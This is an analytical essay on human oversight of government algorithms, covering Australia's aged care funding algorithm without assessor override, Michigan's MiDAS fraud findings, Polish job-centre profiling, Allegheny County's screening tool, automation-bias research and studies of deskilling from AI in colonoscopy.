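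The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the trial independently. The reviewers examined whether the data were complete, whether the instruments measured what they should, and whether the sample over-represented people with high or low needs. They did not examine the model built from the data. They were mainly judging whether the data could support a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining anyone's funding. They thought it prudent to run any such system this way for a period before relying on it. They expected the department to test the model substantially and to use the results when deciding how far a human should keep the final say. They wrote that it was outside their scope to judge whether the tool could perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker, and they urged the department not to rely on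 their opinion alone.

The review found gaps in the use of some assessment tools, which matter more once nobody can override the result. Assessors used the depression scale and the two incontinence scales with fewer than 3% of participants each, or at most about 660 people per scale. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for those scales. That is reasonable, but it still leaves little data on people who have these problems. More worryingly, assessors hardly used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. These tests included the one for Indigenous Australians, the kind of instrument the department later offered First Nations people in place of an override. Since Taylor Fry did not look at the model, its review cannot show whether the gaps made the algorithm less accurate for any of these groups.

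The department also used the 200,000-odd assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm. These are better evidence than the pilot, because assessors were using the tool in ordinary work. But they were done under the old legislation, before the restrictions of November 2025. Nobody seems to have tried the final version of the algorithm before launch with assessors unable to change its results, and that omission is probably the best way to understand what emerged at estimates.

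Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* raises two further technical doubts. The first is that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate, and the errors compound when the algorithm combines them. If each instrument were right 95% of the time and one person needed all 11, all of them would be right only 57% of the time. This probably exaggerates the problem, since most people need only some of the instruments and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The second doubt, which is harder to answer, is about the scores the algorithm builds on, which are experts' judgements of how much support a person would need, given their answers. No study has measured how well such assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare. If the experts underestimated what people needed, an algorithm that reproduced their scores perfectly would still give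 people too little help. Open Forum suggests that the algorithm may systematically award less than experts would, but this is unconfirmed without a comparison on the same people.

### What the complaints and reviews can show

HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints by April 2026. A 91-year-old man in Melbourne died during a ten-month wait that the system had treated as acceptable, according to HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026). His case seems to concern the priority algorithm and the shortage of places more than the funding classes. In a petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a campaigner describes a partner with a brain tumour who went from level 3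 of the old system's four levels to class 3 of the new eight, and who would have to give up physiotherapy as a result. These stories show how much depends on the result, but not whether the algorithm made a mistake or correctly applied a stingy rule.

People have two main remedies after a decision. If the assessment contains an error, such as a wrong answer, a delegate can ask for a correction within 42 days. If the person thinks the result is wrong, they or their registered supporter can ask the department in writing to reconsider it within 28 days of receiving the notice. In June 2026 the government changed the way errors can be corrected. HelloCare called the change inadequate because assessors still could not override the algorithm. A correction helps when an assessor has entered something wrongly, but not when all the answers are accurate and the result is still unsuitable.

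Aged Care Guide gives the following results for requests for review:

| Result | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on, or 59%. This figure does not measure the algorithm's error rate. People ask for a review because they believe something has gone wrong, so their cases should contain far more errors than average. A reviewer might also change a result because an assessor entered a wrong answer or the family supplied new medical evidence, neither of which is a fault in the algorithm.

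The algorithm's failure rate cannot be found by dividing 132 by the number of assessments in a year, which gives less than one in a thousand, because many people who got too little will not have known that they could ask for a review, or will have missed the deadline. Some of the 102 requests without standing may have had a good case behind them but come from the wrong person, since only the older person or a registered supporter can make one. The 215 withdrawals are the largest group and the hardest to interpret, because people may have withdrawn after getting a better result some other way, or because they were too tired or ill to continue. The 92 affirmed decisions are also ambiguous, because if reviewers have to apply the same criteria as the delegates, an affirmed decision may mean only that the algorithm followed the Rules.

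A random sample would settle much of this. The department could pick 1,000 completed assessments at random, send a second clinician who did not know the algorithm's result, and compare that clinician's judgement with the result. At an hour and a half each, this would take 1,500 hours of interviewing, or at most 1% of what assessors already do in a year. Sending two clinicians to some of the same people would also help, because clinicians disagree with each other and the algorithm should not be expected to agree with them more often than they agree among themselves.

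Reviews are a poor way to find errors among people who are frail, confused or alone. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the aged care system, argues in a Senate submission, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), that relying on complaints puts an undue burden on older people and that the system should deal with problems before they lead to a crisis. A welfare recipient in their thirties who received a Robodebt notice could at least look for old payslips, but someone with dementia may not be able to explain what the assessor missed. A daughter or neighbour, if there is one, then has to get the error corrected.

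### The argument from consistency

The government has a better case for fixed rules than many of its critics allow. Aged care funding is limited, and the department believes people with similar characteristics and needs should receive the same amount. If assessors could raise a person's class, applicants with a generous assessor or an articulate relative would tend to do better than those without. Boston's housing staff in the 1960s favoured the applicants they liked. Home care assessors could do the same, even with good intentions, because they meet the person they are assessing but not the people further down the queue.

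Overrides also use money that could have gone to someone else. Moving one person from class 3 to class 4 costs A$7,730 a year, so three such moves cost slightly more than a full class 3 budget for another person. Whoever sets the rules has to consider this trade-off, which clinicians deciding one case at a time have little reason to think about.

A consistent algorithm can still be inaccurate, because it gives the same class to any two people with the same answers, even if they differ in some important way that the tool never recorded. For example, motor neurone disease often worsens quickly, so someone who has it may have the same abilities today as a person with stable arthritis but need far more help within months. Unless the compounding factors capture this difference, giving both people the same class will leave the person with motor neurone disease without enough support. MND Australia's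 *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) is one of several protests by groups whose members have conditions that a general questionnaire may assess poorly.

Fixed rules may not make assessments as consistent as intended. Assessors can no longer change the result, but they still use discretion when they choose the answers that produce it. Whether someone can shower "with difficulty" or "not safely" is a matter of judgement, and assessors who learn which answers lead to a higher class may start to favour them for people they think the algorithm would underserve. No published figures show that this is happening, but Lipsky's account of front-line work gives some reason to expect it. It would be worse than an open override, because it leaves no record of a disagreement and corrupts the data that the department uses to improve the algorithm.

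The Inspector-General accepts that the government introduced the tool to make assessments consistent, but concludes that it also serves to ration care and limit spending. Rationing a limited budget is not improper, but the tool combines in a single number how much help a person needs and how much the government is willing to pay for. When the government will pay for only a little, the result looks to the family like a finding that their mother doesn't need much. A government could keep a fixed budget for each class and still let assessors record what they think the person needs. Both the government and the public would then know how large the shortfall was.

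Removing the override does not save much time either. ANAO counted about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. The slow part of an assessment is the interview, which still takes place. The case for the restriction therefore rests on fairness and cost control, and a more limited override could protect both reasonably well. For example, the department could require a second clinician to agree and publish how often each organisation used the override. It would help only if assessors mostly used it where the algorithm was wrong.

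### The Ombudsman's report and the bill to restore the override

Critics soon compared the reforms with Robodebt. In *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, Egan (2026) reported that Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, in February 2026 whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'". Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, has made the same comparison, and 21 federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking for human oversight. According to the petition, which cites emails released under freedom of information law, the department had warned Rae three days before the launch that assessors would have no power to override the algorithm.

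The comparison with Robodebt is only partly right. Robodebt's calculation was unlawful and demonstrably false for many people, whereas home care assessors apply valid rules and nobody has measured how often the results are wrong. The two schemes are more alike in the position of their staff. Colleen Taylor could see that the debts Centrelink raised were wrong but could not stop them, and an aged care assessor who thinks a result is clinically unsafe can do little more than tell the family how to ask for a review.

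In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. HelloCare and MND Australia objected that the Ombudsman was examining complaints about the tool and not the algorithm itself. The Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed the investigation, and its commissioners called human oversight, transparency and review essential (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

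The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 and found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) sets out the main findings:

- Current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, even when they judge a result clinically inappropriate.
- The department had not adequately explained to the public how answers lead to results.
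- It had not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, one on review and transparency and the other on a body to audit automated decisions.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often people received a wrong one, so the critics' worry in April was partly justified. The report is strong evidence that the department made errors hard to detect and correct.

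Officials had considered the transparency problem before the launch. In an email of 19 October 2025, one of them discussed the Royal Commission's recommendation on independent expert scrutiny and wrote that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later the Ombudsman said that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". Both descriptions are defensible, because regression equations are easy to inspect but hardly anyone outside the department had them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results. Reproducing results is a sensible test, and a university department could do it in an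 afternoon with a few dozen anonymised assessments if the published information is complete.

The Ombudsman recommended changing the law to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. How much that route helps will depend on who can use it and how quickly it works. Unlike an assessor's override, which would take effect in the same assessment, escalation may leave a person with too little help until somebody reviews their case.

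Aged Care Guide reports that Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on health and aged care, has introduced a bill to restore assessors' power to override the algorithm. According to the petition, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. The Senate's inquiry into the wider programme began three days after the launch and was due to report on 24 November 2026. Its terms of reference, listed on the Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025) page, cover fees, prices, hospitals and remote areas but do not mention the assessment algorithm, which suggests it had attracted little attention when senators drew them up.

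The government has also announced an independent review of both the funding-class algorithm and the priority algorithm. It expects to publish the report and table it in parliament in the first half of 2027, by which time the funding algorithm will have been setting people's budgets for more than a year.

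## Whether officials correct a machine's mistakes

No Australian figures can show how well home care assessors would use an override, but officials in other countries have been able to overrule software for years. Those at Michigan's unemployment agency and in Polish job centres accepted a great many bad results. Staff at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania did much better, even though their software was malfunctioning.

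### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, software that compared benefit claimants' reports with those of their employers. When the reports conflicted, MiDAS could find fraud and impose a penalty without anyone at the agency reviewing the case. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reports that the software ran without human backup until 7 August 2015 and decided cases dating back as far as 2007. According to press reports, the agency cut about 400 jobs, roughly a third of its staff, around the time of the launch. A year after the launch, tasks from older cases still made up 33% of the workload, so the remaining staff probably had little time to check the software's decisions.

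Michigan Public (2015) described a claimant named Patterson, who spent $2,000 he had set aside for taxes on a lawyer. The judge found no evidence of fraud. Most people never got that far, and the agency only learned how often MiDAS had been wrong when it went back over the cases under political pressure. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed:

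| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total the agency reversed 43,928 findings, or 70%, according to MIRS News Service, which covers Michigan politics. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reports that the state found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases in that review. The agency's director, Dale (2023), was still quoting the 93% figure years later. The 85% figure is the better estimate for decisions made by software alone because it covers far more of them.

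Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. In others, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them in the weeks they claimed benefit. Robodebt also produced false debts because its income data did not show when people had earned the money.

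Findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often, which suggests that the investigators did some good, although they let nearly 10,000 wrong accusations through. The lower error rate may also reflect stronger cases, because the agency did not choose at random which ones to send them. The review covered only findings that ended in a penalty, so the table leaves out cases that investigators threw out. Without those cases, nobody can calculate what share of the software's mistakes the investigators caught.

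The agency also had a financial reason not to check too closely. Its penalty fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, and MIRS reports that people have linked this growth to MiDAS. After the review, the agency began refunding $20.8 million.

Since August 2015 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency has required trained staff to review every potential fraud case. It confirmed this in a 2017 legal settlement with claimants, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate class action. Complaints continued after human review began. In Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a claimants' lawyer said people called him every day with problems like those of the earlier years. Such a lawyer hears only about the failures, so this is weak evidence of how common they were. Bridge Michigan has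 also reported that the state later awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

### Polish clerks who changed one profile in a hundred

From 2014, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. It used 24 pieces of information, including age, gender, disability and time out of work. A clerk handled every case, collecting most of the information in an interview and matching each answer to a list. The list for the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options.

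According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, 2% of the unemployed were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Job centres spent most of their resources on profile II. People in profile III often had a chronic illness, a disability or an addiction. The rules provided for some help, but in practice the centres offered them little. Someone given the wrong profile could therefore miss out on most of the support they might have had.

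Clerks could accept or refuse the computer's result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics in which they overrode just under 1 in 100 results, so their review can have corrected no more than that share. If the software put 10% of people in the wrong profile and every override was correct, about 9% would still have been wrongly profiled.

The small number of overrides is a concern because there are strong reasons to doubt that the software was accurate. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that it failed basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analyses. The state audit office also judged the system ineffective and found that it could lead to discrimination.

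The Polish clerks were also sceptical of profiling. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called it useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Training the clerks to be more sceptical would therefore not have addressed their reasons for accepting the computer's answers, although automation bias is usually explained as too much trust. AlgorithmWatch says they mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and that they also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned an override, a risk they avoided by accepting the computer's answer.

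In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) studied the same clerks through interviews, documents and statistics. They attribute the reluctance largely to policy and the way offices were run. They also found clerks working around the system without openly correcting it. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person expected. The true rate of correction was therefore higher than 1%, by an unknown amount. Australia's home care assessors might also work around their system.

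*How context matters* (2025), another study of the Polish system, sorts the influences on front-line oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and criticises earlier research for concentrating on mental limitations. The criticism is fair, at least for these job centres, because more time per case and a rule protecting clerks from blame for a reasoned override would probably have improved oversight more than a course on automation bias.

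Poland's government moved to abolish profiling by December 2019 because of a court ruling, not because of the overrides. The Constitutional Court had ruled in 2018 that the government acted unconstitutionally by deciding for itself what data the tool could use, which was a matter for parliament.

### Allegheny County's faulty risk scores

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a machine-learning model that uses the family's official records, such as earlier contact with child welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health services. It produces a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will be reported again or removed from home. If the removal score reached 18, the screen showed a "mandatory"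 label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

A fault then caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Database queries returned zeros in place of real information, so the model sometimes scored families using an incomplete history. The county disclosed the fault, which allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to work out the score each family should have had. They could then compare how workers responded to correct and incorrect scores. Researchers could not ethically have introduced these errors on purpose, since that would mean giving false information to people who protect children.

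The study covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those that the law required workers to investigate and those about families already under investigation. The workers clearly paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but among families whose correct score put them in the mandatory group, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

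The officials did not follow the tool blindly. They investigated 66% of reports that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were especially good at spotting risk that the tool had understated. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest.

The most persuasive result rests on the decisions of social workers, not on the model's estimate of the correct score. After an investigation, a social worker who has visited the family decides whether to open a case. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. The call workers had picked out families that seemed to need help.

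Allegheny's workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Except in the highest band, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable drop in investigations when the tool had overstated the risk. 57% of wrongly labelled families were still investigated, though some would have been anyway, because a family just below the threshold is still at fairly high risk. Michigan's errors were mostly false accusations, the kind of error Allegheny's workers caught less often.

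The workers also seem to have corrected individual scores without discovering the fault behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected it if the screen had listed the information behind each score. A worker who reads a family's records and partly ignores the score will often make the right decision without realising that the score is wrong. That protects the family, but somebody still has to find and repair the fault. By the definition of over-automation used here, the call workers corrected mistakes but did not notice or understand much about them.

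De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good result. Workers heard the call and had time to open the records themselves, so they could see the true history even when the model's inputs contained a false zero. They had learned to screen reports before the tool existed, which may not be true of their successors. The fault was also relatively easy to detect. If the model had instead given too much weight to poverty, for example, every record on the screen would have been correct, and the workers would have had nothing to contradict the score.

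### Experiments on automation bias and selective adherence

Field studies rarely allow researchers to change one thing at a time, but public administration scholars Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did so in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants had to make a decision about schoolteachers after seeing a prediction of how a teacher would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

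In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. Whether the advice came from a machine or a person again made no significant difference.

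The experiments show that people did not favour the machine over the expert, but they do not show that people resisted bad advice. If someone follows a wrong prediction from either source, it does not help the teacher that both were equally persuasive. The comparison is still useful to an agency because it suggests that at least some apparent over-trust in computers is a general willingness to accept advice, which replacing the software with an expert's memo would not fix.

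The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants. They also showed no special deference to the algorithm, but this time there was no sign of selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this is because the study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made officials unusually alert to discrimination.

In that scandal the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small errors in their paperwork, and demanded that they repay their entire childcare allowance. Many fell into severe debt. One of the authority's tools, a machine-learning model, scored applications for risk and sent the riskiest to officials for checking. The model's factors included whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

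Selective adherence would make the human check an unreliable way to correct the model's bias. When the model flags a foreign parent, officials who already suspect such parents of fraud are less likely to look for an innocent explanation, because the flag seems to confirm their suspicion. The experiments make this account plausible but do not prove it, because nobody recorded how officials would have judged the same files without the score. The software was also only part of the cause. The authority and the courts at the time read the law as requiring full repayment, which ruined families however their files had reached an official.

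The explanation for the civil servants' result is also uncertain. They may have become fairer, or they may have recognised what the survey was about and answered carefully. Officials could differ from the general public for reasons unrelated to the scandal. Repeating the experiment several years later, when fewer officials remember the scandal vividly, would help distinguish these explanations.

Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, examined 35 systematic reviews of AI in government and found surprisingly little about automation bias. They did find some evidence that officials follow algorithms that confirm their suspicions. They also found that attitudes predict behaviour poorly, since officials sometimes use tools they distrust and ignore tools they trust, which is consistent with the case of the Polish clerks.

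Broader research on people working with AI gives little reason to assume that adding a reviewer helps. In a 2026 review, Margondai and colleagues discuss an analysis of 106 experiments and conclude that combining a person with an AI system often produces worse results than the better of the two alone. They describe automatic acceptance of the machine's output as the main way such teams fail. Most of the experiments used fairly simple systems from before the current generation of AI, and their results varied enormously, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office. But the risk that a reviewer makes results worse probably grows as software improves, because more of the answers they could change are already correct.

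### When review makes errors more common

This can be worked out exactly for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a claimant committed fraud. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *r* the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and *w* the share of its right outputs that the reviewer overrides. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output makes it right and overriding a right output makes it wrong. So:

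Final error = (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) + *a* · *w*

The first term is the machine's mistakes that the reviewer misses, and the second is the new mistakes that the reviewer adds. Take 1,000 decisions by a machine that is right 90% of the time, with a reviewer who overrides 40% of its wrong outputs and 5% of its right ones:

- The machine gets 100 decisions wrong. The reviewer fixes 40 of them and misses 60.
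- The machine gets 900 decisions right. The reviewer spoils 45 of them.
- The total is 60 + 45 = 105 errors.

Review has raised the error rate from 10% to 10.5%, although this reviewer is eight times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. Review reduces errors only if (1 − *a*) · *r* is larger than *a* · *w*, where *a* is the system's accuracy and *r* and *w* are the probabilities that the reviewer overrides a wrong output and a right one. This means *r*/*w* must be larger than *a*/(1 − *a*). At 90% accuracy, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one.

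The same reviewer has very different effects on better and worse machines:

| Machine's accuracy | Error without review | Error with review | *r*/*w* needed for review to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | 51.8% | above 0.18 |
| 70% | 30% | 21.5% | above 2.3 |
| 90% | 10% | 10.5% | above 9 |
| 99% | 1% | 5.6% | above 99 |

The top row shows the accuracy of the fraud findings that MiDAS made on its own. Almost any reviewer would have improved on them, but running a system that still got half of its accusations wrong after review would have been absurd. In the bottom row, a reviewer who seems conscientious increases the error rate more than fivefold.

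The table holds *r* and *w* constant, but in practice they will change. A reviewer who finds that the software is nearly always right will probably override it less often, and both numbers will fall. The formula also gives all errors equal weight. In the example above, the reviewer removes 40 errors and adds 45, but most people would still want the review if the 40 were false findings of fraud and the 45 were small overpayments that went unrecovered. And where there are more than two possible answers, as with the eight classes in Australian home care, a reviewer can correctly reject a wrong answer but replace it with another wrong one.

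The formula does not suit Allegheny very well either, because it works only when the machine's output and the final decision are answers to the same question. Workers there declined to investigate 43% of the wrongly labelled reports and 34% of all labelled reports, so they must have gone against many correct labels. By the formula, this looks like poor reviewing. But the label only means that a family's score is high, and a worker may have a good reason not to investigate such a family, for example because somebody has just done so.

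### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Governments have mostly written human review into their rules without measuring whether officials correct the machine's mistakes. Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines this precisely, and *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) shows that European data protection law had still not fully defined it.

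Green first argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require of them. Someone who approves everything can still satisfy a rule against purely automated decisions. Officials who do use their discretion often use it badly. Police in London thought that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and in several studies did so more harshly for Black defendants. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning does not reliably help, and in some experiments it led people to trust wrong recommendations more.

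Human review that doesn't catch a system's mistakes can be worse than no review. It reassures legislators and the public, so agencies get to use systems that they would otherwise have had to improve or abandon. It also shifts blame from the system to the staff who use it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" for staff to review. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, although he had himself put the system's error rate at 96%.

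Green also finds a contradiction in the reasoning of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which in 2016 allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no point in showing judges a score that is never allowed to change a sentence. If it is allowed to, its quality matters, and the judge's discretion is no substitute for checking it.

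Green opposes leaving the software to decide alone. Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted to use an algorithm for important decisions would first have to justify it in writing and produce evidence that the proposed form of review works. The public would then be able to examine the justification, and the agency could not start using the algorithm without approval.

Human review might work if it were better designed than most has been so far. Green concedes that this is an open question and that some improvement is likely. One promising method, called cognitive forcing, makes reviewers commit to a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. Zerilli and colleagues add that warning judges about a tool's low accuracy may reduce automation bias, as simulated trials suggest, and that holding reviewers accountable for their decisions may also reduce it. But reviewers have to be accountable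 for agreeing with the machine as well as for overriding it. In Poland, clerks expected blame only for overriding the computer, which made them less willing to correct it.

Where a machine is clearly better at a task, Zerilli and colleagues recommend effectively barring staff from changing its output. The arithmetic for a 99% accurate machine implies the same. This reasoning could justify Australia's ban on overriding home care classifications if the algorithm were shown to place people much more accurately than assessors do, but nobody has shown this.

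Allegheny is the best evidence against Green's pessimism, though Green cites it as an exception. It is only one office, and its staff had several advantages at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Still, it shows that reviewers with their own source of information, enough time and practice at the task can catch errors that would have harmed children.

These advantages cost money, because a reviewer who reads the file and reaches a preliminary decision first has already done most of the work that the software was supposed to save. Allegheny could afford this because it had bought the tool to help workers choose which families to investigate, and it kept the workers. Robodebt's projected savings depended on officers not reading files, and Michigan's agency let the software issue findings on its own while the agency was losing staff. Green is probably right about agencies that automate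 to cut staff, since they are the least likely to pay for review that works and have the strongest reason to say that a human is in the loop.

An agency that disagrees could test itself fairly cheaply by slipping files with known answers into its reviewers' ordinary work and counting the overrides. The test would need far more files that the machine got right than files it got wrong. If the machine is 90% accurate and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors, review does harm once the reviewer overrides more than about 4.4% of right outputs. If reviewers overrode five of 100 right outputs, the true rate could easily be between 1% and 9%, so the agency still wouldn't know whether review did harm. With 50 overrides in 1,000, the range would narrow to roughly 3.6% to 6.4%.

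## Whether people lose skill when a machine assists them

The call workers in Allegheny County had learned to screen reports of child abuse before they began using a risk tool, which probably helped them notice when its scores were too low. Few offices measure how well their staff judge cases without a tool, so it is hard to tell whether people keep such skills after years of using one daily. The best-known evidence that AI weakens skill comes from doctors who examine the bowel for early signs of cancer, because they do measure something similar.

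### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in November and December 2021. The tool marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres were in a randomised trial that switched the tool on or off by date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The team compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. They left out the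 first 100 examinations at each centre after the launch, while doctors were getting used to the tool.

The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in 145. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the tool and were less motivated and focused without it.

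### Other explanations for the fall

This was an observational study, and the doctors examined different people in the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after AI was introduced. But researchers can adjust only for what the records contain, and the records gave no reason for the examination for 37% of patients.

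The change in workload is a bigger worry. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Doctors inspect the bowel mainly while withdrawing the camera, and busier doctors may withdraw it faster. The study does not include withdrawal times, so this cannot be checked.

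With the tool on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also lower than before it was introduced. Different patients or hurried examinations would explain a fall both with and without the tool. A loss of skill might too, since the software can mark only what the doctor points the camera at. But the fall with the tool on was small enough to be chance, so this comparison is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

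Margondai and colleagues point out that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which they think is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection seems weaker than the one about workload, because advanced adenomas are often large, and a doctor who had become a little less careful would probably miss small growths first.

To rule out ordinary drift, the Polish team argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much within a few months. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that AI eroded those skills in that time. How carefully doctors looked could change that quickly, so if AI did cause the fall, it more plausibly changed their habits than their abilities. Replying to letters about the study, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also headed *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial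 intelligence in colonoscopy*, the team said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions.

### Trials and studies from 2026

The closest thing to a retest is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The two studies' rates are not directly comparable because the Norwegian team counted examinations in which the doctor found any polyp at least 5 millimetres across, a measure that doesn't need a laboratory result.

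| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the tool was removed. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate of a 31% fall lies outside this range, so the Norwegian results are fairly good evidence against a lasting loss of that size.

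The result for inexperienced doctors is less reassuring than it looks. Their rate appears to have risen, but the rise almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. Doctors in training should also improve over the 17 months or so that separated their first and final phases on average, so the figures might look much the same if AI had held some of them back. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, too few to tell.

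Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the tool had been removed, while the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. The Norwegian team suggests that any loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone. But a government office rarely gives up its software. It is more likely to lose access for a morning when a server fails, and its staff would then be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

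At a Japanese hospital, doctors kept getting better at finding growths without AI over three years in which they used it in other colonoscopies. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a published comment on these results, accepts that this makes deskilling less of a concern, but points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without the tool, and also found more of the larger adenomas. The comment suggests that the tool may distract doctors with trivial growths.

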